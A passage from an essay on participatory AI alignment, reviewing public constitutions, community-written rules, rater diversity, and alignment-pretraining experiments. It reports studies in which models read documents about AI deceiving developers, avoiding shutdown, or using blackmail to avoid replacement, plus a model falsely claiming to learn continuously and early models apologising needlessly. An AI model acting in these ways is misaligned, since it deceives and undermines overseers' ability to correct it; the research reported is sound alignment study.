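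The public constitution also has no principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, whereas Anthropic's own constitution had four. The people those principles would have protected had no vote on the public constitution, and Huang and colleagues warn that a constitution made by US adults is unlikely to reflect other publics.

Few people would oppose the 75 principles that remained, such as that the model should be truthful, respectful, easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. Some are so vague that agreeing to them commits no one to anything, such as choosing the response that is "more convenient", "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". Huang and colleagues measured how divided the votes on each statement were by subtracting the gap between the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes from 1, so an even split scores 1. The median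 was 0.25, and they suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". The result shows that Americans share many hopes for a chatbot. But, as in the Apertus survey, participants judged general rules without seeing any of a model's answers, so they may still have disagreed about how to apply them.

Suppose that the 30 percent who think assisted dying is always wrong form one opinion group and the other 70 percent form the second. A rule that the model should call assisted dying acceptable for terminally ill adults would score 0 despite 70 percent support, because nobody in the smaller group supports it. The opposite rule would also score 0. But a rule that the model should present the main views without choosing between them would score 0.81 if 90 percent of each group supported it. Group-aware consensus thus tends to favour Overton pluralism when a society is divided,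 and the public constitution does ask for balanced information "that reflects all sides of a situation". This seems a good result for a public model, because people who disagree about assisted dying would still agree on how the model should handle the question.

The protection extends only to groups that Polis detects, so a minority that votes like a larger group on most subjects has no veto, even on the subject that matters most to it. In this example, the ten percent who would allow assisted dying for any adult in unbearable suffering belong to the group of 70. If someone proposes that the model discuss assisted dying only for people who are terminally ill, the other 60 in that group agree, the ten object, and all 30 opponents accept the rule as the narrower option. The score is 60/70 × 1, or about 0.86, so the rule passes and the model stops mentioning the view held by the ten.

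The constitution also does not rank its principles. They favour respecting human autonomy, discouraging self-harm and being as law-abiding as possible, and these aims conflict when a terminally ill man asks for help to die. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, but say the trade-offs will need "much more human input and care" in practice.

### What the public's rules changed

Anthropic trained both models with Constitutional AI, its method of training a model on another model's judgements of which answers better fit a list of principles. The two models had the same pretraining, helpfulness ratings, prompts, settings and random seeds, so only the constitutions differed. Nobody made this comparison for OpenAssistant or Apertus. Anthropic's two models were the size of Claude Instant, which was small by 2023 standards, and were far weaker than current models.

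| Measure | Model trained on the public's rules | Model trained on Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions on many subjects, percent correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics, percent correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules made almost no difference to ability or helpfulness. The last row is hard to interpret, because Huang and colleagues call the score harmfulness in their table and harmlessness in their text. If the text is right, raters found the model trained on Anthropic's rules slightly safer. Either way the gap is small, since a 22-point lead on this scale means winning about 53 percent of direct comparisons.

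A clearer difference appeared on BBQ, a test that asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them. A biased model answers with a stereotype. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with especially large improvements on disability and physical appearance. The principle about accessibility for disabled people may explain the improvement on disability. Anthropic called the overall difference "clear but small". Because there was only one finished model for each constitution, it is hard to know how much the scores would have varied if the training had been repeated with other random seeds.

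On American opinion surveys, both models resembled liberals slightly more than conservatives, and the choice of constitution didn't measurably change this tilt. The public's model matched every political group less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give an opinion more often, while the people surveyed had usually given one. Although a representative sample of citizens shaped this model, its survey answers were less representative of citizens, which is a failure by the standard of distributional pluralism. But participants had asked for an impartial assistant, so this may be what they wanted.

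The public's model was more willing to answer controversial questions that have a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model replied that it had no view. It said dogfighting should be banned, while the other model asked to change the subject. It also refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because one of the public's principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". Two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out differences like these, so the examples show that the constitutions could change an answer, but not how often they did. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

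One answer shows a risk of training on every principle the public supports. When the researchers asked the public's model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to improve continuously. The other model correctly explained that it didn't learn from new experiences. The public had voted for a principle favouring responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". The principle is reasonable, but a model can satisfy it by making a false claim about itself, even though several other principles require honesty.

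### The choices that stayed with the organisers

The sample was less typical of Americans than its demographics suggest. To take part, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the previous month and read news about it in the previous four months. The organisers added this filter because early trials without it had attracted spam and confused replies. They assumed it would cause little bias, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of a product have never read an article about it or discussed it with friends or family. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) more cautiously calls the sample "roughly representative". It represented people who were already paying attention to AI and left out many others whom AI would also affect.

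CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria that it and Anthropic had set in advance. Some removals were for technical reasons; a constitution can't make a chatbot report crimes to the police, for example. Others were closer to political judgements, such as when the moderators rejected a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records and to design it in a way that limits illegal use. Anthropic admits that "reasonable people can disagree" with these decisions. Outsiders can search the published data for decisions they would have made differently, but participants had no formal way to challenge the moderators' decisions.

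The organisers also merged similar statements and rewrote them all as instructions to choose one response over another. Merging prevented an idea from counting many times because many people had submitted it, but it discarded evidence that they cared about it. Anthropic was unsure whether merging was right. The organisers gave no principle extra weight for its score or for how much it mattered to people, so avoiding scary responses counted as much as telling the truth.

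Perhaps the most important choice was how much weight to give harmlessness in training. Early versions of the models answered "hey" by apologising for their inappropriate and harmful previous responses. Anthropic traced this to training data that rewarded harmlessness much more than helpfulness, and reduced the weight of the harmlessness data. The apologetic version needed fixing, but the weight also determines how often a model will risk some harm in order to help, and no participant voted on it. Anthropic also reused the prompts it had written for its own constitution. It later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts.

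Anthropic doubted that its own team could have trained the models without working closely with the inventors of Constitutional AI. The public therefore depended on a few specialists at one company, and on that company's willingness to use the result. The organisers told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but participants had no vote on whether a product would adopt their constitution.

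### Community Models

CIP's next project reduced this dependence. *Community Models* describes open-source tools that any group can use to write a constitution and apply it to an openly available model. Members propose and vote on principles in Polis, and group-aware consensus selects those with high support in every opinion group. The project seems to be the closest thing to a second round of the 2023 experiment.

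The main technical change is that the model applies the constitution when it answers, not during training. For each question, the model considers which parts of the constitution are relevant, writes a draft, checks it against the principles and revises it before the user sees it. The underlying model stays the same, as it did for the Discord communities that adjusted a bot's instructions with Botender. A group can therefore change a rule without paying for a training run, although every answer takes several steps instead of one.

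CIP tried the tools with several communities and describes three of them. Journalists in Sri Lanka who cover technology policy wanted a model that could work in Sinhala, Tamil and English, knew about local government and the country's data protection law, and explained technical ideas with local examples. Nigerian digital influencers wanted a model that would warn them about ethical problems with privacy and misinformation, respect the country's varied religious and cultural norms, and suggest local solutions before foreign ones.

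The third group, the Second Life Project, consists of people returning to society after long prison sentences. Standard advice to someone in distress is to talk to a therapist, but therapists who work for a parole department can pass on what they hear to parole agents. Under the group's constitution, the model had to recommend a lawyer before a parole officer in every case and consider the psychological effects of long imprisonment. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed the point about lawyers. This example is a strong argument for letting affected people write the rules. A national sample of 1,002 adults would include few former long-term prisoners, and Polis would be unlikely to identify them as an opinion group, so their most useful principle might never reach the cut-off.

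All three groups finished their constitutions and had a working model, but in many cases the people who had written the rules hardly used it. CIP attributes this partly to the kind of product it had offered them. Current models adapt well to individual requests, so someone using a chatbot alone can ask for the behaviour they want, and a shared constitution adds little. The groups had found it easier to agree on abstract values than to name what existing models got wrong. People also choose tools mainly for their usefulness, and ChatGPT was useful without requiring them to attend meetings.

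CIP concludes that collective rules are worth more where an institution chooses the system and individuals can't adjust it, such as a school district's tutoring program, a hospital's triage system, or a court's case-management software. It advises future groups to start from specific failures of existing models rather than from principles, and to plan who will use the rules before writing them.

This is a reasonable lesson, but CIP gives no figures for participation or use, and no comparison with the same model answering without a constitution. Low use may also be weaker evidence about a public model than it first appears. The woman whose father has asked her to help him die could ask a chatbot for a Catholic view or a lawyer's view, but only if she thinks of it. People who don't know what to ask for get the default, which somebody still has to choose.

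### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI made the same point about defaults when it consulted the public on its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In earlier pilot studies, about 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the early results led directly to some changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, reports a larger effort with over 1,000 participants in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

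Participants judged answers to specific prompts, whereas people in the American experiment and the Apertus survey judged only general rules. Each participant saw five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four candidate answers, explained their ranking and rated written criteria for a good answer. They could also add their own criteria.

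To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to its GPT-5 Thinking model and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and weaker on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80 percent is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on human preference data, which could account for some of the agreement.

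OpenAI then looked for changes that would reduce the disagreements. A researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, while a reasoning model separately drafted its own and tested which ones brought the rankings closer together. The company focused on preferences that participants widely shared, so deep disagreements were as unlikely to produce a rule as they were under group-aware consensus.

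LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary from a company that sells access to chatbots, lists the main results:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | It clarified an ambiguous rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
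| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | More research and product work needed |

OpenAI made all three decisions in its internal review. Reviewers weighed what participants wanted against the company's safety policy, changes it had already planned, and dangers it had not asked participants to consider. A good argument for this is that a person who ranks four answers to one request for a campaign message has no reason to think about what happens when somebody sends a million such requests. OpenAI also notes that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the danger of emotional dependence.

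The argument would support asking participants again with those dangers explained, but OpenAI didn't do this. It also didn't check its final proposals with them, and it lists legitimacy among its own concerns about the process. In the American experiment, a formula turned votes into principles, and the organisers exercised their discretion in setting it up. OpenAI treated the public's preferences as one consideration among several and could reject a popular proposal after hearing it. But an accepted proposal changed the rules for one of the world's most widely used chatbots, not just for a research model.

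The arrangement hadn't changed by March 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI lists public input among its reasons for revising the document and says it is investing in further consultation. Members of the public can therefore complain about a rule or take part in a survey, but they have no vote on the decision.

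### What the participants' reasons showed

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the next publication from the survey, released about 15,000 of the criteria that participants had rated and written, covering 986 prompts. In a follow-up study, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria slightly more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The criteria thus capture part of what people want, including people who didn't help write them. But the follow-up tested how well the criteria measure preferences and didn't ask anyone to approve changes to the Model Spec.

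Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of the criteria. The full version includes criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. The short version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen for their high average ratings. Unlike group-aware consensus, a high average doesn't require every opinion group to agree, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

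A prompt from a parent who wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay shows the difference. The four criteria in the short version include affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones and avoiding expressing personal opinions. Many people would defend the first of these as equal respect, but a religious parent might see it as the model taking sides. Under group-aware consensus, a single opinion group of such parents could have blocked it. Hitzig and colleagues note with this and other examples that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

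## How far the choice of contributors changes a model

Anthropic's experiment showed that rules from the American public could change a model's answers, but it compared those rules with rules from a company's staff, not with rules from another public. If any reasonable group of contributors would produce much the same model, a community gains little by governing the data. To see whether the choice of contributors matters, researchers have compared ratings from different groups of people and trained models on documents that describe how an AI behaves.

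### Who rates and which model wins

Most preference datasets contain little information about the raters. To fill this gap, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and asked about their backgrounds and values. Nearly everyone wanted AI models to be factual and fluent. But when participants rated how important it was for a model to reflect their values, the average was 54 out of 100, with a wide spread.

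Each participant then had about six conversations with chatbots in late 2023. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

The models' ranking varied with who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa, and one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Part of this variation is noise, and people in different places also asked about different things. But preferences also differed among participants who asked almost identical questions, such as "Does God exist?"

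Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew some panels of 10 to 100 people from samples that roughly matched the American and British populations, and other panels of 100 from men only, white people only or people aged 45 and over only. Each panel picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers calculated how well that model suited everyone else.

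Small panels chose badly more often than large ones, as expected from chance. If 60 percent of a country prefers one model to another, a random panel of ten will have a majority for the less popular model about one time in six. For a panel of 100, the chance is below one in fifty. Panels of American men also tended to choose worse for the whole American sample than mixed panels did. Panels of white Americans chose models that suited the whole sample better than the mixed panels' choices did, but suited non-white participants worse. A community that checked only average satisfaction would have missed the harm to non-white participants.

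No model suited most people. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45 percent chance of coming first against three random rivals, compared with 25 percent by chance. This is a reason to offer several versions of a public model, or one that users can steer. But the participants judged finished models, so the study shows that the choice of raters affects which model wins, but not whether it affects what a model learns from them.

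### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts related to gender. Each answer was rated on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, producing 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filters, so that raters would see a range of potentially offensive ones. Raters of the same answer gave different scores in 85 percent of cases.

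Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the five-point scale.

The team then trained one model on women's ratings and another on an equal number of men's, and did the same for liberals and conservatives and for white and Black raters. They repeated each comparison with seven base models, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the resulting answers. In other experiments, they kept the raters the same and changed how they processed the ratings. The table gives the first option's score minus the second's, where 0.05 is five percentage points:

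| Options compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Female or male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating or a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| Every rating or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | −0.203 |

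The choice of raters changed the models by at most five percentage points. The treatment of disagreement and the training algorithm each affected toxicity more than the raters' sex did. Given the same ratings, one common training method reduced toxicity by 0.159 and another by only 0.020. Engineers usually decide how to handle disagreement and which algorithm to use. On this evidence, a community that carefully balanced its membership but left these decisions to engineers could have less influence on the model than the engineers do.

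The result for unanimous ratings probably exaggerates the harm of requiring agreement. Raters agreed completely on only about 15 percent of the answers, so the model trained on unanimous ratings had far less data. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both reduce the ratings of each answer to one. Averaging cut toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242) and clearly more than majority voting (0.158). An average preserves some of the minority's opinion, which a majority vote discards.

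But a model can become less toxic without becoming more pluralistic, and the scores also depend on the AI model that gave them. If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as white liberals would than as other people would, models trained on white or liberal raters' judgements would score higher without being better for anyone else. Ali and colleagues checked the scores against human experts and found 85 percent agreement, but a better test would be to have members of each group judge both models.

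People within a group also disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Sex, ethnicity and politics therefore only roughly predict what a person will think of an answer, and a community with the right proportions of each could still lack important views.

### Answers too alike to reveal a disagreement

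Raters can express different values only if the answers they choose between differ in values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answers usually do. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help. The researchers had selected answers that leaned towards tradition or secular reason, or towards security or self-expression. In every country, substantial numbers of people preferred each kind of answer.

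The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all leaned towards secular reason and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 percent of the participants' preferences.

Developers usually collect answers for rating by independently sampling one or more models. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time, and an answer that emphasised security 30 percent of the time. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a rater who would like the reply to mention faith may have to choose among four secular replies, and the data will show only which one the rater disliked least.

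A simple model shows how much information is lost. Let v be how secular an answer is, from 0 to 1, and let w be how strongly a rater prefers secular answers. With the same function σ as in OpenAssistant's reward model, the probability that the rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

σ(w(v₁ − v₂)).

Suppose a secular rater has w = 2 and a religious one has w = −2. If the answers have v₁ = 0.9 and v₂ = 0.8, the secular rater picks the first answer 55 percent of the time and the religious rater 45 percent, so their ratings look almost alike. If v₂ is 0.1 instead, the figures are 83 and 17 percent. A project would need about 36 times as many ratings of the first pair as of the second to estimate w equally well. If the answers are equally secular, w drops out of the formula, and the project can't estimate it from any number of ratings.

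Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with one that emphasised security from 30 to 53 percent.

The researchers used simulated raters to test how the variety of answers affects what a model learns. An AI judge always picked the answer that better fitted one chosen value, such as tradition, and two Llama models were trained on its choices. The judge then compared the trained models' answers with the original models' for fit with that value. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers, including PRISM's original ones from 21 models, won about half the time, as expected by chance. Those trained on the varied answers, which all came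 from one model, won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Real people pursue several values at once and change their minds, so a real community would probably see a smaller gain.

The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44 percent include the rater's explanation of their choice. At least ten people rated the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion on those answers divides.

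The three projects paid these raters but gave them no role in governance. Researchers chose the scales and decided how to use the ratings. PRISM's participants picked their own topics, but Kirk and colleagues still call such participation "thin" because people who give feedback rarely share in the profits or other benefits.

A community would also need control over which answers its raters see. OpenAssistant's volunteers had this control because they wrote the competing replies themselves, but judging from the project's experience, ranking a model's own answers appears to work better. Asking the model for varied answers could give the community some control while still letting it rank the model's own output. Someone must still decide what counts as varied, because a model left to itself might write four answers about assisted dying that all permit it under slightly different conditions. The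 community would do better to list the positions that must appear.

### Documents about how an AI behaves

Ratings can only favour some of a model's existing answers over others, but a document can describe conduct the model has never shown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what its training text says about AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI.

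One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced about 9 percent of the text to remove most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus millions of AI-written documents, such as news articles, lectures and film summaries, which made up about 1 percent of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems misbehaved, for example by deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown. In the other's, they faced the same temptations but acted well.

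The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a good option and a harmful one. The added documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios but not the other 1,503, which came from textbooks on AI safety.

| Text about AI | Harmful choices in covered scenarios, percent | Harmful choices in other scenarios, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
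| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and helped even in scenarios that no document described. They also helped more than removing discussion of AI from the training data, perhaps because a model trained without examples of an AI facing a temptation doesn't learn how one should respond.

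All four models then received the same fine-tuning, which included examples of safe behaviour. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. The documents also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1 percent of training before fine-tuning. That model ended up choosing the harmful option 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model trained on about ten times as much of this material, spread throughout its training. The documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

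This is good evidence that a small amount of text can change how a model answers questions about its own conduct, but weaker evidence about values in general. The models were small, the team trained only one for each condition, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than real behaviour. The models barely differed on personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. Nearly every community would also agree that an AI shouldn't deceive its developers, and nobody tested whether documents could give a model a disputed view, such as one on assisted dying.

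Documents that give reasons may influence a model more broadly. A 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, *Participatory alignment mid-training through community-written narratives*, describes related work at Anthropic by Li and colleagues, who used stories generated from a written specification of how an AI should behave. Training on stories that drew on the values behind the rules generalised better than training on the rules alone. A community applying this finding would have its members explain why an assistant should mention palliative care, as well as state that it should.

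### What remains after further training

In March 2026 OpenAI tried the same kind of documents on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of that model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither set. All three then had the same further training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The rewards came from tasks such as mathematics and coding, and OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

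On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions finished in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller. On most conversational tests, there was little difference between the versions trained on documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AI, and both scored at least as well as the version trained on neither. The version trained on misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on well-behaved AI on a test of concern for people's well-being, but worse on a test of whether the model would use blackmail to avoid being replaced. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

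OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made AI misconduct more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour from later training. If so, contributors could make an issue more prominent to a model without changing the model's position on it. Two communities could then write opposite stories about assisted dying and end up with much the same assistant. OpenAI calls its results preliminary, and different or additional documents might work better.

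Anthropic has had similar difficulties. Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A model could therefore answer well on every question a community's members had discussed and still fail to reflect their values on a question they hadn't discussed.

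Some training does generalise widely. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning at OpenAI to encourage beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in domains outside their training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Models may learn more from practising good behaviour for a reward than from reading about it. This is encouraging for training values into models, but less so for people who contribute only text, because whoever designs the scenarios and rewards has a more effective way to shape the model's values.

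### Stories written by a community

The LessWrong post proposes that members of the public write stories about how a good AI assistant would act, for use in mid-training. The hope is for "a million authors of alignment" and an open model that they could both own and influence. According to the post, people can now own an open model but hardly influence its behaviour, while participants in research on commercial models have some influence but little ownership.

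Stories would add detail that ratings can't capture. A choice among four answers conveys at most two bits of information (log₂ 4 = 2). A nurse could instead write a story about an assistant talking to a woman whose father has asked her to help him die. The story could show what the assistant asks first, when it brings up palliative care, and what it does when her brother joins the conversation and objects.

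Stories might also protect minority views better than a majority vote on ratings would. Like pretraining, mid-training should preserve some of the mix of views in the text, including a view that appears in only a tenth of the stories, at least until fine-tuning narrows the model's answers.

Tice and colleagues tried AI-themed fiction, with poor results. One set consisted of 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Another had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being who followed a list of principles. Neither worked nearly as well as the documents about specific dilemmas, though the second set helped somewhat when the researchers told the model it was that being.

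The length of the stories may be part of the reason. The rewritten classics averaged about 169,000 tokens and the stories about the virtuous averaged about 12,000, much of it scenery and plot. The documents about dilemmas averaged about 700 tokens and dealt mostly with the AI's decision. They also resembled the test questions more closely, which may matter more than length. So a community should probably ask for short accounts of a single hard decision. These would also suit volunteers, since Benkler found that peer production works best when the pieces are small.

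The quantity of writing needed is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, or roughly 255 million English words. To produce that much, OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers would each have had to write about 19,000 words, the length of a short book. A million contributors would need to write only about 255 words each, but no project described here has attracted nearly that many people. Less text might be enough, because Tice and colleagues' models changed most early in mid-training. A project could also have a language model write variations on each story, but that could bring back the uniformity that Zhang and colleagues found.

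The proposal assumes that stories written by people would work better than synthetic ones, partly because a capable model might recognise synthetic stories as fabricated and discount them. This is plausible, but Tice and colleagues and OpenAI both used AI-written text, so their results can't confirm it. The post includes no experiment and calls its ideas "pretty rudimentary". It also gives little detail about who would reject unsuitable stories, although that person could shape the model as much as any author.

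A direct test would have two communities with different moral views write about the same dilemmas. Researchers would train one copy of a model on each collection, give both copies the same fine-tuning, and then ask them new questions, including some on subjects neither community had covered. If the copies answered alike, the choice of community would have made little difference. Each of Tice and colleagues' full training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. At the same rate, training a finished model of that size on another billion tokens would take less than 40 hours, plus time for fine-tuning. The writing would probably cost far more than the computing.

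### Which stage gives contributors the most influence

Contributors seem to have the most influence in the last stages of training. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, documents changed a model's behaviour most when they were added near the end of its basic training, before fine-tuning. In OpenAI's experiments, reinforcement learning then had a larger effect than the documents did on tests that didn't resemble those documents. The American public's constitution also took effect late in training and measurably reduced stereotyped answers. This conclusion is provisional because nobody has compared ratings, stories and a constitution from the same community.

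Under the formula used to train Apertus, a developer could easily override an earlier contribution. Suppose a model can either set out the main views on assisted dying or refuse to discuss the subject, and training on a community's stories raises the probability of a full answer from 10 to 60 percent. This multiplies the odds of a full answer by 13.5, from 1/9 to 3/2. The developer then gives refusals a reward 0.1 higher than full answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Apertus's settings, this multiplies the target odds of a refusal by about 28. The target probability of a full answer falls to about 5 percent, below the original 10 percent.

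If the developer rewarded both responses equally, the target would stay at 60 percent. Earlier contributions are therefore most likely to keep their influence on subjects that later training doesn't address. This may partly explain why the documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment had such a lasting effect, since the safety examples in their fine-tuning mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, not deception or the pursuit of power. Later training is more likely to address assisted dying, because any rule about suicide or medical advice could affect it.

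A community that supplies stories or ratings should therefore negotiate over the later stages of training too. It could ask to set the rewards itself, or require the developer to ask the model the same questions before and after the final training and publish both sets of answers. With an open model, the community could run the final stage itself, but anyone who downloaded the resulting model could train it again.

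## Whether volunteers may set values for everyone

If a community of volunteers controlled every late stage of training, writing the stories, rating the answers and setting the rewards, a few thousand people would decide what a public model tells millions of others about assisted dying. Political theorists disagree about who is entitled to make such a decision, and skewed participation weakens the volunteers' claim far more under some theories than others.

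### The people who do the work

In the commons tradition, the people who build and maintain a resource make its rules. Ostrom's irrigators looked after their canals and decided among themselves how to share the water. Garrido-Merchán points out that such a commons is not open to everyone. Ostrom's communities had rules and membership, unlike the pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay, which herders ruin by overgrazing. Volunteers who have maintained a dataset for years could likewise argue that strangers may join them but may not outvote them without contributing.

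Volunteers have a better claim to set values for everyone if joining is easy. In classical Athens, about a fifth of the citizens typically came to the open assembly, which acted on behalf of them all. In a 2022 symposium on Hélène Landemore's book *Open Democracy*, the political theorist Daniela Cammack argues that people's absence doesn't show they are comfortable with others deciding unless everyone who wished to attend could have done so. An open project can come close to meeting that condition, but a lottery can't because it turns willing people away.

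Free licences also give dissenters the right to copy the data, change the rules and start a rival project, which citizens who lose a vote can't do with their country. The members who stay have therefore in some sense agreed to the rules.

Volunteers are a skewed sample of the public, which weakens the inference that people who don't take part consent. Landemore replies to Cammack that people who work for a living have little time, and that even in ancient Greece, according to Aristotle, farmers rarely attended assemblies. Someone missing from an AI project may never have heard of it, or may be too ill to take part. The right to copy a project and start a rival version mostly helps contributors, since most readers of Croatian Wikipedia never followed the dissenters to a rival edition. If doing the work earns volunteers a say, it should also earn one for the people who wrote the billions of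 pages from which the model learned to write. They did much more of the work than the volunteers, whose ratings only adjust the model, and nobody consulted them.

### Everyone the answer affects

Under the All-Affected Principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The idea goes back to Roman law, and Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* (2024) credits its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but saw that it could extend participation beyond a country's own citizens. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

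Robert Goodin accepts that conclusion in his chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). He argues that neighbours have reason to vote together because they tend to have more frequent, more varied and deeper dealings with one another, and standing rules save them from bargaining over every dispute. Proximity matters only because it usually brings such dealings. Governments can now affect people on the other side of the world just as strongly, so the same reasons favour giving those people a vote. Goodin would leave local matters to local voters and create a higher tier of government for matters that cross borders. His argument applies well to a public model, because a nurse in Dakar who consults it every day has more at stake in its answers than a volunteer's next-door neighbour who never uses it.

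People with more at stake might seem to deserve more votes. Goodin thinks that one vote each is fair when a body decides a wide range of matters, because each person's larger and smaller stakes roughly balance out. They don't balance out in a body with a single task, such as a water board, and they wouldn't in a committee on a model's answers about assisted dying. Suppose that 10 of the committee's 1,000 voters are terminally ill and that each has 50 times as much at stake as anyone else. If votes were proportional to stakes, the ten would have 500 of 1,490 votes, or 34 percent, instead of 1 percent. But Goodin warns that people who report their own stakes will exaggerate them, and if all 1,000 claimed the maximum, the ten would again have only 1 percent. An assembly responsible for all of the model's values could avoid this problem by giving everyone one vote.

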